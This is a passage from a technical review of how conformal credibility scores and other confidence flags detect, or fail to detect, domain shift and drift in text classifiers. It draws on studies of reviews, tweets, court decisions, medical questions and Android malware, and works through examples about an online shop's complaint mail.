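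Some of the apparent changes of source may be changes in text length. The three review collections were IMDB movie reviews, Yelp reviews of businesses, and SST-2, a set of passages from movie reviews. The SST-2 passages average 10 words and the IMDB reviews 231. With RoBERTa trained on IMDB, distance separated SST-2 with an AUROC of 97.8 per cent, though both collections are about movies. When the two collections were swapped, the AUROC was only 87.2 per cent. Direction also mattered between the two collections of longer reviews. The AUROC was 97.5 per cent for detecting Yelp reviews with a classifier trained on IMDB, but 84.7 per cent for detecting IMDB reviews with one trained on Yelp. A flag tested in one direction may therefore not work equally well in the other.

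All eight scores did poorly on the shuffled headlines, though neighbour distance did best. A person would see at once that a string of random words is not a headline, but RoBERTa's embeddings seem to have depended much more on the words than on their order. Shuffled headlines on a familiar subject were therefore embedded near real ones.

The distance score used by Baran and colleagues ranks texts in nearly the same order as one form of credibility, which they did not compute. In this form, the nonconformity score for a label is the distance to the nearest training text with that label. The label of the nearest training text overall then has the largest p-value, so credibility depends only on the distance to that text and never rises as the distance grows. The AUROC depends only on how a score orders the texts, so it would be the same for both scores, apart from ties. The right-hand column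 is therefore a reasonable guide to how distance-based credibility would have performed with RoBERTa. It is a weaker guide to a DWAC, whose training arranges the embeddings differently.

These results concern foreign text and not mistakes, which can be quite different targets, as Arora and colleagues' Yelp reviews showed.

### Financial text, news and tweets in 2026

The most recent evidence comes from *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, August 2026). Zheng, Li and colleagues trained models to find the names of people, organisations and places in company filings with the US financial regulator, then applied them to financial news and to tweets on general topics. The models label entities within a sentence, and the flags use ordinary confidence signals instead of conformal credibility, but the study addresses the same practical question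 of which outputs to send to a person.

Zheng and colleagues trained on about 1,000 sentences and tested on about 300 from each source. They used BERT and the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a language model that writes out the entities it finds. All three models are small by 2026 standards.

On the filings, the smaller Qwen model made at least one mistake in 34.3 per cent of sentences. Zheng and colleagues ranked the sentences by the probability the model gave to the words of each entity, and kept the top 40 per cent. Fewer than 2 per cent of those contained a mistake. Out of every 100 sentences, the system rejected 60, including nearly all of those with mistakes (about 34) and about 26 that were entirely correct.

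The same signal was still useful on financial news. When the system accepted only a small share of sentences, the error rate fell from 58.8 per cent to roughly 15 to 25 per cent, which is still too high for most automatic uses.

On tweets, about 95 per cent of outputs contained a mistake, and none of the signals could be used to pick out a usefully large set of correct ones. This was partly because so few were correct that even a perfect flag could accept only 5 tweets in 100 without error. But the signals also ranked the tweets badly. Averaged over all possible thresholds, the error rate among accepted tweets was between 92 and 95 per cent. A random ranking would give about 95 per cent and a perfect one about 80. The tweets also contained about two entities each, compared with one per sentence in the filings, so the model had more chances to make a mistake in each tweet.

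The signals did better at ranking individual entities. The table gives their AUROC for telling wrong entities from correct ones. The first row is for BERT and the others are for the smaller Qwen model.

| Signal | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT's softmax probability | 92% | 63% | 62% |
| Probability of the whole output | 84% | 66% | 63% |
| Probability of the entity's own words | 80% | 69% | 72% |
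| Agreement among five repeated answers | 69% | 67% | 68% |

The two signals that performed best on the filings deteriorated most on other sources. A developer who chose a signal by its in-domain results would have picked one of the worst for tweets. Zheng and colleagues attribute the poor performance of one signal, the probability of the whole output, to Qwen's fixed answer format, which was full of brackets and field names. Once Qwen had learned the format, it gave those symbols a probability near one regardless of the input, so the average stayed above 90 per cent on tweets even when the answer was wrong. A text classifier built on a language model could have the same problem if it writes its label inside a fixed template. Developers can avoid this by measuring only the probability of the label.

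Agreement among repeated answers remained a good way to rank predictions, but its highest values became misleading. On news and tweets, accuracy fell instead of rising in the group with the greatest agreement. The model could give the same wrong answer five times in a row. A rule that accepted only unanimous answers would have selected the group where agreement was misleading.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a system should check for a severe shift first and rank individual predictions only if the text passes that check. They leave the design of such a check to future work.

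### Testing whether a question fits the calibration set

*SConU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a check of this kind for each input to a language model. The method calculates a conformal p-value before it builds a prediction set. Its score is the model's predictive entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. The formula is the same as for credibility, but the score doesn't depend on a candidate label, so each question gets a single p-value. The system declines to answer when that p-value is low.

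Their main test used Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Answering such questions is close to classification. They calibrated prediction sets on one subject and applied them to the others, with a target error rate of 28 per cent. They could not set the target much lower because, in the worst subject, none of the model's repeated attempts produced the right answer for about 27 per cent of the calibration questions.

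With a cut-off calibrated on psychology, the prediction sets usually missed the right answer more often than the target allowed, and for mathematics they missed it 83 per cent of the time. The model's confidence in the correct answers was lower in mathematics, so the psychology cut-off excluded most of them.

Many of these failures were visible, however. With psychology or biology as the calibration subject, the average prediction set for other subjects contained less than one answer, so many sets were empty. An empty set at the 28 per cent level means a credibility of 0.28 or less. Although Wang and colleagues do not use the term, this is indirect evidence that credibility falls when the subject changes, even with a score based on probabilities. But this threshold is very lenient and could flag up to 28 per cent of ordinary psychology questions.

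After Wang and colleagues removed the questions with low p-values, the error rate for mathematics fell from 83 to 15 per cent, and the other subjects also met the target when psychology was the calibration subject. With some other calibration subjects, the error rate still exceeded the target. A stricter version fixed this by counting a calibration question towards the p-value only if that question's own prediction set, built from the other calibration questions, contained the right answer. This can only reduce the count, so the system declines to answer more often. When psychology or biology was the calibration subject under the stricter version, each remaining question had a single answer in its set, and in most subjects all of those answers were correct.

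These results differ sharply from those on the tweets, but the two studies measure different things. Wang and colleagues' error rates cover only the questions that the filter accepted. A filter could reach 15 per cent on the mathematics questions by accepting half of them or only a handful, and it would be of much use only in the first case. The filter made little difference on familiar questions. For Qwen2, a 7-billion-parameter model, it reduced the error rate on health questions from 10.2 to 9.4 per cent, against a target of 10 per cent.

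A question that passes the filter may still not be exchangeable with the calibration set, although Wang and colleagues describe the filter as removing questions that break exchangeability. The test measures only entropy and rejects only unusually high values. If the model answers a mathematics question wrongly with great certainty, the question has low entropy and a high p-value, so it passes the filter, and its prediction set is likely to contain only the wrong answer.

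## Which changes over time the flags catch and miss

Domain shift can occur even when a classifier's text keeps coming from the same source. The online shop's products, rules and customers' vocabulary change over time, while the classifier and the calibration set stay the same. Some of these changes lower credibility and others cannot affect it, and they also differ in how much harm they do.

### How quickly accuracy falls

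In *Building for Tomorrow*, Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022) trained classifiers on one year of text and tested them on every other year. They used tweets about gender equality from 2014 to 2019, general tweets from 2013 to 2020, and Amazon book reviews from 2000 to 2018. Within each collection, every year had the same number of texts and the same class proportions, so neither could explain a change in performance. On the gender-equality tweets, even the best language model, BERT, lost more than 10 per cent of its performance on tweets from five years later. The losses on general tweets were small, and performance on later book reviews held steady or improved.

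Vocabulary explains part of the difference. In both tweet collections, about 60 per cent of the words in a year's vocabulary appeared in no other year. Book reviewers used a more stable vocabulary, which also shrank over time, so the early reviews used to train a classifier already contained most of the words in later ones. Alkhalifa and colleagues measure this with a familiarity score, which is the number of words in the later texts that also occur in the training texts, divided by the number that do not. If 8,000 of 10,000 later words are familiar, the score is 4, and if 6,000 are, it is 1.5. The score's correlation with performance was between 0.49 and 0.58, so it accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the variation. A developer can compute it before labelling any of the later texts.

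Stepanova and Ross (2023), in *Temporal Generalizability in Multimodal Misinformation Detection*, found that random test sets overstated how well their classifiers performed on later posts. They classified Reddit posts from the Fakeddit collection, each a title with an image, as true or fake. Macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) was 0.85 when they drew the training and test posts at random from the same eleven years, and 0.78 when they trained on earlier posts and tested on the last four months. With six classes instead of two, the scores were 0.60 and 0.52.

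A second experiment used training data up to May 2017 and tested on five later periods. It also repeated the tests with the proportions of true and fake posts held constant.

| Test period | Fake posts | Accuracy | Accuracy with constant proportions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| November 2017 to April 2018 | 76% | 82% | 60% |
| May to September 2018 | 73% | 79% | 59% |
| September 2018 to February 2019 | 41% | 48% | 46% |
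| February to July 2019 | 37% | 48% | 45% |
| July to November 2019 | 31% | 40% | 42% |

Accuracy fell by 42 points in the original data but by only 18 when class proportions were held constant, so the changing mix of classes probably caused more than half of the fall. Most of the fall came between the second and third periods, so a team that checked its classifier after six months and found little wrong could not have predicted the next six months from that check.

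Later texts can also be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to the classifier's age. In *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Ovcharov (2026) trained language models to predict whether Ukrainian courts had granted, partly granted or dismissed a claim. XLM-R, a multilingual transformer, trained on decisions from 2008 to 2013, had a macro F1 of 67.2 per cent on decisions from that period and 46.9 per cent on decisions made after the full-scale invasion of 2022. But a model trained on the post-invasion decisions scored only 60.3 per cent on them. About 7 points of the 20-point fall reflect harder cases, and about 13 reflect the age of the training data. The larger version of XLM-R had a bigger fall, from 68.2 to 41.0 per cent.

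In a study of tweets about Covid-19 vaccines, the age of the training data seems to explain the classifier's whole drop in performance. Chuang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Domain Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models for Text Classification*, trained BERT on six months of tweets to recognise opposition to vaccination. Its macro F1 was 0.654 at first and averaged 0.509 over the next 13 months. With full supervision, BERT averaged 0.687 on the later tweets, so they were not harder to classify. FLAN-T5-XXL, a much larger language model, had a far smaller gap between its scores without any later data (0.795) and with full supervision (0.841).

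Researchers disagree about whether the choice of model affects how well a classifier holds up over time. Alkhalifa and colleagues found that the best classifier on current data usually stayed the best on later data. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, found that models with the best fit to the training period often decayed fastest. On Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, networks that read the words in order started with lower errors than a network that averaged the words, but their errors grew faster. This pattern did not appear when the models assigned scientific abstracts from 2000 to 2025 to seven subjects. Most models had an average AUROC of 97 to 98 per cent on that task and lost about 3 points on later years. DeBERTa-v3 was the most stable model on the reviews but lost 6.5 points on the abstracts, more than nearly every other model. A developer therefore cannot assume that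 a model that holds up well on one task will do so on another.

Newer language models can also do better or worse on more recent data. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on benchmarks with dated items. Both did worse at predicting citations in more recent scientific papers and better at answering questions about more recent news.

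### New topics and vocabulary

Suppose the shop starts delivering to parcel lockers, and customers write about door codes and full compartments. Credibility falls only if the network embeds these messages far from its training texts. The network may place "My parcel is stuck in the locker" among ordinary delivery complaints because of the word "parcel". Credibility then stays high, and the label "delivery" is probably right.

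Some networks cannot represent a new word. When Alkhalifa and colleagues used fixed word vectors, they assigned zeros to any word without a vector, so it added nothing to the representation of the text. A message that differs from last year's complaints only in such a word then gets almost the same embedding and credibility. Transformers such as BERT split an unknown word into familiar pieces, so the word still affects the embedding. Card and colleagues' text network starts from fixed GloVe vectors, so it may be less sensitive to new words than a transformer.

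A simple formula gives the effect on the whole stream of messages. Let *a* be the share of familiar messages that the system flags, *d* the share of new-topic messages it flags, and *q* the share of messages that concern the new topic. The total share flagged is

(1 − q)a + qd = a + q(d − a)

Suppose the method flags 5 per cent of old messages and 60 per cent of messages on a new topic. If the new topic grows to 10 per cent of all messages, the overall flag rate rises from 5 to 10.5 per cent. But if the network embeds the new messages among the old ones, the method flags both at about the same rate, and the overall rate stays at about 5 per cent however common the topic becomes.

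### New classes

The same formula applies to messages about a data leak, but the shop's classifier has no class for them, so every such message that is not flagged gets a wrong label. If 100 of 1,000 messages concern the leak and the flag catches 60 per cent of those, the other 40 are accepted with wrong labels.

That detection rate may be optimistic. Customers who write about stolen card details use many of the same words as customers who dispute a charge, and training did not teach the network to separate the two. In Baran and colleagues' test on headlines about unseen subjects, a softmax threshold gave a = 5 per cent and d = 18 per cent. At those rates, if a tenth of the shop's mail belonged to a new class, the flag rate would rise only from 5 to 6.3 per cent, and 82 of the 100 messages about the leak would get a wrong label and no flag.

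New material can also appear within an existing class. Ovcharov found that the F1 score fell most for dismissed claims, by 21.8 points, and attributed the drop to new grounds for dismissal under martial law. One of the classifier's three labels is still correct for these decisions. Flagging them is useful if the classifier gets them wrong, but the remedy is to add examples to an existing class, whereas the data leak requires a new class.

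### Changed class proportions

A given text gets the same credibility as long as the classifier and the calibration set stay the same. If a courier strike multiplies the delivery complaints, the credibility of each complaint doesn't change. The strike only changes how many messages of each class arrive, so the overall share flagged is the average of the classes' flag rates, weighted by the new proportions.

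Suppose the system flags 2 per cent of billing complaints, 3 per cent of delivery complaints and 12 per cent of complaints about faulty goods, which are rarer in the training data.

| Month | Billing | Delivery | Faulty goods | Share flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary month | 50% | 40% | 10% | 3.4% |
| Courier strike | 20% | 75% | 5% | 3.3% |
| Product recall | 20% | 20% | 60% | 8.2% |

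The flag rate barely changes during the strike, although the classifier's probabilities for messages between billing and delivery are now out of date. During the recall it more than doubles, although every message resembles complaints the shop has received before. The flag rate is therefore an unreliable sign of a change in class proportions, and can even be misleading. Calibrating each class separately at 5 per cent keeps the expected false-alarm rate at or below 5 per cent for every class, and therefore for any mixture of classes. This prevents the rise in false alarms during the recall but does not help detect the strike.

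The Fakeddit results show how much a credibility flag could miss. The share of fake posts fell from 76 to 31 per cent over two years, and Stepanova and Ross found that this made the label "fake" much less reliable, even where the classifier still recognised the same share of the fake posts. Any post that resembles earlier fake posts gets a normal credibility score, whether it is fake or true. As true posts become more common, a larger share of the posts labelled fake are true, but this change cannot be detected from any single post.

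### Changed meaning of the labels

The hardest change to catch is one in which the correct labels change but the texts stay the same, and credibility provably cannot detect it. The credibility c(x) of a text x is its largest p-value.

1. The p-values depend on the text, the candidate labels, the trained network and the stored calibration scores, but not on the true label of x. Once the system is running, c is therefore a fixed function of the text.
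2. For any threshold t, the system flags the texts for which c(x) ≤ t. Call this set A. Which texts belong to A does not depend on their true labels.
3. The share of flagged texts is the probability that a text drawn from the incoming mail falls in A. If the distribution of texts is the same before and after the change, so is this probability.
4. Step 3 holds for every threshold, so the whole distribution of credibility stays the same, including its average and its spread.

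Collecting more texts does not help detect the change. If the texts are drawn independently, a sample of any given size has the same joint distribution before and after the change, so any statistical test on the texts is equally likely to raise an alarm in either case. This applies to softmax probabilities, distances, neighbour counts and every other score computed from the text alone.

Suppose the shop receives 1,000 messages a week, including 100 disputes over delivery fees. Its classifier correctly sends all 100 disputes to billing and misclassifies 40 of the other messages. The shop then reassigns fee disputes to the delivery team. The classifier now makes 140 errors a week instead of 40, but it flags the same number of messages as before. The fee disputes may even have some of the highest credibilities, because the training data contain many examples like them.

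Such changes also happen in medicine, where a new trial can change the correct answer to a question about a treatment without changing the question's wording. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes two collections of medical questions, MedRevQA and MedChangeQA, in which the correct verdict can change as new evidence appears. Eight large language models did much worse on questions that required an up-to-date verdict, and often gave the outdated one.

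The proof holds even if the texts change, as long as their embeddings keep the same distribution, because a score based on embeddings cannot separate two texts with the same embedding. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a new family of malware whose recorded features match those of harmless apps. The classifier has no access to what makes the malware different.

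A change of rule often leaves some trace in the texts. Customers may mention the new fee policy, and that wording might lower credibility. But the flag would then be responding to the wording, so it would miss every fee dispute that does not mention the policy. The only general remedy is to label new texts. The labels reveal errors directly, and adding these texts to the calibration set also changes the scores with which the system compares each later text.

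### Harmless changes that raise the flag

A distance-based flag can also respond strongly to a change that causes no errors. Suppose the shop introduces a web form that adds a standard line to every message, and this moves each embedding a distance of 1 in a direction in which the training texts do not vary. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance to every training text rises by 1. Every weight in the DWAC vote is then multiplied by exp(−1), or about 0.37, so the class probabilities and predictions do not change.

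Credibility based on total weight falls after the change. Suppose the calibration texts' total weights for their correct labels are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the system flags the 5 per cent of messages with weights below 5. After the change, it flags every message whose weight would once have been below 13.6, so the false-alarm rate rises from 5 to about 14 per cent even though accuracy is unchanged.

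Real embeddings move in this way, at least on average. Thomas and colleagues embedded web documents from three large collections and found that the average embedding moved further from its 2013 position almost every year. The movement within one collection could be as large as the distance between two collections. Some of the movement came from changes in which pages were collected rather than in how people write. Some of the sharpest changes in the mix of documents came in 2017, when Common Crawl, the organisation that gathers the pages, began to cover many more websites.

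News about Covid-19 contained many new terms, but they did little harm to a classifier that had not been trained on them. In *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) trained a classifier to recognise articles from unreliable publishers, using 4.2 million articles from 2017 to 2022. They measured the correlation between predicted and true labels, where 0 means no better than chance. It fell from 0.46 on familiar years to 0.33 on other years. But when they removed every article about Covid-19 from the training data, the classifier did slightly better on those articles (0.46) than on familiar subjects (0.43). Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that established publishers covered the pandemic much as they had covered earlier news. They did not compute credibility, but a flag sensitive to vocabulary would probably have sent much of the pandemic coverage to human reviewers without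 improving accuracy.

A classifier's score can fall as an author's style changes over a career, even though the correct label stays the same. In a test on six nineteenth-century French novelists, described in *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), the average probability that the classifier gave when confirming an author's own work was 0.949 for books published within a year of each other and 0.811 for books published fifteen years apart.

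A rise in the flag rate from 5 to 14 per cent could therefore mean that a tenth of the shop's mail concerns a data leak, or that the shop has redesigned its web form. Staff cannot tell which from the rate alone, but they usually could by reading a few dozen of the flagged messages.

### Why a random calibration set hides drift

Split conformal prediction normally divides the labelled texts into training and calibration sets at random. Card and colleagues, for instance, shuffle their data before splitting it. *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* (2024) explains that a random split is appropriate when the data are exchangeable, and splits the data in time order when they depend on what came before.

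When dated texts are split at random, calibration texts have an advantage that future texts won't have, because the training set includes other texts from the same period. Suppose the shop has messages from 2023 to 2025. If a calibration message is about a warehouse fire in May 2024, the training set probably contains other messages about the fire, but it can't contain any about a new event in 2026. This advantage may be large, since more than half of a year's vocabulary on Twitter can be absent from every other year. Texts in a random test set have the same advantage, so the false-alarm rate looks correct in testing and rises as soon as the system goes into use.

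A dated split puts the latest texts in the calibration set. The shop would train on 2023 and 2024 and calibrate on 2025, so the calibration texts would also lack contemporaries in the training data. To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose the nonconformity scores of texts that have such contemporaries are spread evenly between 0 and 20. Lacking them adds 4 to every score, and each year since the end of training adds another 1.

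| Calibration set | Range of calibration scores | Threshold for 5% false alarms | Range of scores in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random, 2023 to 2025 | 0 to 20 | 19 | 5 to 25 | 30% |
| Latest year, 2025 | 5 to 25 | 24 | 6 to 26 | 10% |

The dated split removes most of the excess. Some remains because the 2026 messages are a year further from the training data than the calibration texts are. If the only change were the steady drift of 1 a year, both methods would give 10 per cent. A dated split corrects for the sudden loss of training texts from the same period, but not for the gradual drift.

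The dated split also makes the flag less sensitive because its threshold is higher. A foreign message with a score of 22 would be flagged under the random split but not under the dated one. The network also loses the most recent year of training data, which is often the most useful for classifying new messages. If the shop later retrains on all three years to recover that loss, the calibration scores will have come from a classifier it no longer uses.

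Developers can get a useful forecast by holding out both a random sample and a set of later messages. They train on part of the messages from 2023 and 2024, calibrate on a random sample of the rest, and compute credibility scores for the messages from 2025. In the example, 30 per cent of the 2025 messages would score below the 5 per cent threshold, and the developers would learn this a year before customers noticed a problem. Since the 2025 messages have labels, the developers can also check whether the classifier is wrong more often on flagged messages than on the others.

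Evidence on model accuracy supports using recent data. Thomas and colleagues tested 19 open language models on 12 dated collections and tried to predict each model's score for the following period. Predicting with the latest year's score alone gave an average error about a third smaller than predicting with the average of all earlier years. With monthly scores, the error was about a fifth smaller. They did not study conformal scores, but calibration also uses past texts to represent new ones, so recent texts should work better there too.

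No way of splitting the data guarantees the stated rates if the texts keep changing. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that, on one real dataset, ordinary conformal prediction stayed far below its 90 per cent coverage target for a substantial period.

### Credibility on ageing malware

A search found no test of a DWAC, or of any conformal credibility score, on timestamped collections of ordinary text, so the evidence that credibility scores can reveal ageing in text classifiers is indirect. The closest long-term test used Android apps.

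Transcend, a system by Jordaney and colleagues, used credibility to decide which predictions of ageing malware detectors to reject. Its first evaluation simulated the passage of time by training on one collection of apps and testing on another. Barbero and colleagues point out that this made the change unusually abrupt and easy to detect. By their measure, the training and test malware differed more than three times as much as in apps that had evolved naturally.

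For the successor, Transcendent, they collected 232,848 harmless and 26,387 malicious apps dated from January 2014 to December 2018. They trained and calibrated on the 2014 apps and tested on each of the following 48 months. The classifier, Drebin, is a linear support vector machine that separates the two classes by which features, such as a permission or a web address, are present in an app. The method has four steps.

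1. Measure how far each calibration app lies from the boundary between the classes. An app close to the boundary counts as strange.
2. For a new app, compute the p-value of the predicted class by comparing it only with calibration apps of that class. This p-value serves as its credibility.
3. Choose a credibility threshold for each class that gives the best F1 score on the accepted calibration apps while rejecting fewer than 15 per cent.
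4. Reject new apps below the threshold for their predicted class and send them to an analyst.

Without rejection, the classifier became worse than random guessing in less than a year. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the 48 months for three calibration methods. The first uses one calibration set, as in split conformal prediction. The other two divide the 2014 apps into ten parts and calibrate on each in turn.

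| Calibration | All apps | Accepted by credibility | Accepted by probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One calibration set | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Ten parts, p-values combined | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Ten parts, majority vote | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

With the first two methods, the F1 score on accepted apps stayed above 0.8 for two years, which doubled the classifier's useful life. Rejecting apps based on the classifier's own probability hardly helped. Adding a threshold on conformal confidence raised the result for the method with a single calibration set from 0.76 to 0.89 but made little difference to the other two methods.

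Barbero and colleagues also report an F1 score of zero on the rejected apps for the first two methods, which means that the classifier recognised none of the rejected malware. They conclude that it would have misclassified all the rejected apps, but this does not follow, because F1 does not count harmless apps that the classifier correctly passed. The system rejected about 26 apps a day, or some 38,000 over four years, which is more than all the malware in the collection. At least 12,000 of the rejected apps must have been harmless, and the classifier may have labelled many of them correctly. There could therefore be many more false alarms than the F1 score suggests.

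The large advantage over probability is also hard to attribute to the p-values themselves. With a single calibration set, both measures rise with an app's distance from the boundary, so within each predicted class they rank the apps in the same order, apart from ties. With a separate threshold for each class, either measure could in principle have rejected nearly the same apps. Part of the difference may come from the threshold search, which tries random values between 0 and 1. This suits p-values because they spread over the whole range, but may work poorly for probabilities if most of them are close to 1. The classifiers used for the probability tests were also slightly worse before any rejection. The experiment is better evidence that rejection can extend a classifier's useful life than that only credibility can do so.

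Rejecting by probability worked much better on PDF files, which changed little over the roughly five weeks of collection, but rejecting by credibility still worked better. CP-Reject, another rejection method built on conformal prediction, used a different classifier and nonconformity score. It failed to separate good from bad predictions on the Android apps, so a conformal p-value does not guarantee a useful flag.

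### From apps and source code to text

A test on source code, split by date, is somewhat closer to text. *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (Wang, Lenihan and Wang, 2025) presents Prom, a system that uses conformal credibility and a measure of confidence to flag predictions. One of its five tasks used classifiers trained to recognise eight types of security bug in programs from 2013 to 2020 and tested on programs from 2021 to 2023. In a pilot study, a bug detector trained on code from 2012 to 2014 had an F1 score above 0.8 on code from the same years and below 0.3 on later code.

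Prom calibrates on a random tenth of the training data. For each new program, it selects the nearest half of the calibration programs and multiplies their nonconformity scores by a weight that shrinks with distance. If the new program is far from all of them, the weighted scores become small, fewer of them exceed the new program's score, and its credibility falls. Prom can therefore flag a prediction because the program is far from the calibration data, even when the classifier's probabilities look normal. It decides whether to accept each prediction by a vote among four nonconformity scores.

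Averaged over all five tasks, Prom caught 96 per cent of the wrong predictions, and 86 per cent of its flags were correct. The other four tasks changed the programs or the type of network but did not split the data by date, so these averages do not measure how well Prom detects ageing. The averages also suggest that about two-thirds of the test predictions were wrong. If so, flagging every prediction would have caught all the errors, and about two-thirds of the flags would have been correct, so Prom's gain is smaller than the averages first suggest.

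The malware result is most likely to carry over to text classifiers that record which words are present, since Drebin's list of features has the same form. It also depends on how close new items are to the decision boundary. The score rejected much of the evolving malware, evidently because it had drifted close to the boundary. A message on a new subject can instead contain a word that points strongly to one class, which places it far from the boundary and gives it high credibility. A distance-based score such as the DWAC's total weight could do better on these messages, but with more false alarms when wording changes harmlessly.

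Malware authors alter their apps to escape detection, as spammers do with their messages, but the shop's customers have no such motive, so their wording may drift more slowly. The meaning of "malicious" is also fairly stable, whereas a company can quickly redefine its complaint categories. That redefinition would not make Transcendent reject more messages.

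## Repairing conformal guarantees after a shift

After a shift, the limits that conformal methods place on false alarms and missing labels may no longer hold. Each of the proposed repairs requires either labels for some of the new texts or an assumption about how the new texts relate to the old ones.

| Repair | What must hold | Data from the new domain | What it restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight calibration texts by how common such texts have become | The labelling rule is unchanged, and such texts occurred before | Unlabelled texts | Average coverage |
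| Weight calibration texts by class | The texts within each class are unchanged | Unlabelled texts | Average coverage |
| Adjust the error level after each answer | Nothing about the shift | The true label of each text, soon after the prediction | Coverage over a long period |
| Calibrate on a well-chosen recent period | The last few periods resemble the present | Labelled texts from every period | Approximate coverage at the present time |
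| Recalibrate with the help of an audit model | The labelled sample represents the new texts | A few hundred labelled texts or more | Average coverage, and better coverage of hard texts |

This research mostly aims to produce prediction sets that contain the true label often enough. It rarely examines flags, so the effects on credibility described below are derived from the formulas, not from experiments. They matter because a repair can restore coverage but also stop predictions from being flagged.

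### Weighting the calibration texts

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, addressed the case where the texts change but the labelling rule does not. They give each text a weight that measures how much likelier it is in the new data than in the old:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Suppose app messages made up 10 per cent of the online shop's old mail and make up 50 per cent of its new mail, while letters fell from 90 to 50 per cent. An app message then has a weight of 5 and a letter a weight of 0.56. The weighted p-value of label y replaces the count of calibration texts with a sum of weights:

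p(y) = (w(x) + total weight of calibration texts with sᵢ ≥ s(x, y)) / (w(x) + total weight of all calibration texts)

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary p-value.

The proof changes only one step of the original. Suppose again that we know the n + 1 examples but not which one is new, with the other n coming from the old data. The probability that example i is the new one is proportional to p_new(xᵢ) times the product of p_old(xⱼ) over all the other examples. The labels don't affect this probability because the labelling rule is the same for old and new texts. Dividing by the product of p_old over all n + 1 examples leaves w(xᵢ), so each example's probability of being the new one is its share of the total weight. The rest of the proof uses these shares instead of shares of the count, and the true label's p-value is again at most ε with probability at most ε.

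*JAWS* (2022) also requires that the new data contain only kinds of text that could have occurred in the old data. Otherwise p_old(x) is zero and the weight is infinite. Complaints about a data leak, for example, would probably violate this condition if no customer had ever had reason to write one. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the new distribution must also be fixed in advance, independently of the calibration data.

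Nobody knows how probable a real text is in the old or new domain, but developers can estimate the ratio of the new probability to the old by training a second classifier to tell old texts from new ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives a text a 5/6 probability of being new, the text's weight is (5/6)/(1/6) = 5. This requires new texts but no labels for them. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* tested estimated weights on low-dimensional data, and the estimates can become unreliable with large text embeddings.

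### How weighting can silence a flag

In the earlier example with 19 calibration texts, a message had an ordinary p-value of 0.10 as a complaint and 0.05 as an order. Suppose each calibration text has a weight of 0.1 and the message has a weight of 5. One calibration text is at least as strange as the message is when labelled a complaint, so that label's weighted p-value is (5 + 0.1)/(5 + 1.9) = 0.74. The weighted p-value for an order is 5/6.9 = 0.72.

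| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Credibility | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Prediction set at an error level of 0.10 | Empty | Complaint and order |

The warning is now a prediction set that contains every label. This is reasonable, since the calibration texts contain little information about which labels are possible for messages of this kind. But the message no longer stands out as strange, because its credibility and confidence are almost the same as those of the message from the customer who complained about one parcel and ordered another (0.80 and 0.30). Staff therefore cannot tell a message that is neither a complaint nor an order from one that is both.

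The example is extreme because the weights average 1 over all the old mail, so a calibration set in which every weight is 0.1 lacks the old texts that most resemble the new mail. A larger calibration set would include some of them, but it would not restore the warning, because the guarantee now limits false alarms among the new texts. At an error level of 5 per cent, the system flags at most 5 per cent of the new mail on average. If half of that mail comes from customers of a company the shop has just bought, the system can flag at most a tenth of their messages on average. A developer who wants both the guarantee and the warning can use weighted p-values for the prediction sets and unweighted credibility for the flag.

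### Limiting the new text's weight

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* uses fixed weights instead of estimating the ratio. Developers choose a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration text, for example halving it with each year of the text's age, and the new text always has a weight of 1. However, coverage can then fall below the target, by an amount that depends on how far the calibration data differ from the new data.

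In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a four-step method that estimates the calibration weights from the data and limits the weight of the new text.

1. Embed the calibration questions and a batch of unlabelled new questions.
2. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart, and use its probabilities to weight the calibration questions.
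3. Replace the new question's own weight with the largest weight of any calibration question.
4. Compute a single threshold and use it for the whole batch.

In the shop's example, the largest calibration weight is 0.1, and the p-value for a complaint becomes (0.1 + 0.1)/(0.1 + 1.9) = 0.10. The complaint's credibility is low again, but the exact guarantee no longer holds. Lin and colleagues prove that coverage stays close to the target if questions with similar embeddings have similarly distributed nonconformity scores, a condition that nobody can check without labels for the new questions.

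They also relate the method to an effective sample size m, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Nineteen equal weights give an effective size of 19, but the size is much smaller if a few weights dominate. Their result implies that the smallest possible p-value lies between 1/(m + 1) and 1/(√m + 1). A credibility threshold of 0.05 can therefore never flag anything if m is below 19, and can always flag a sufficiently strange text if m is at least 361.

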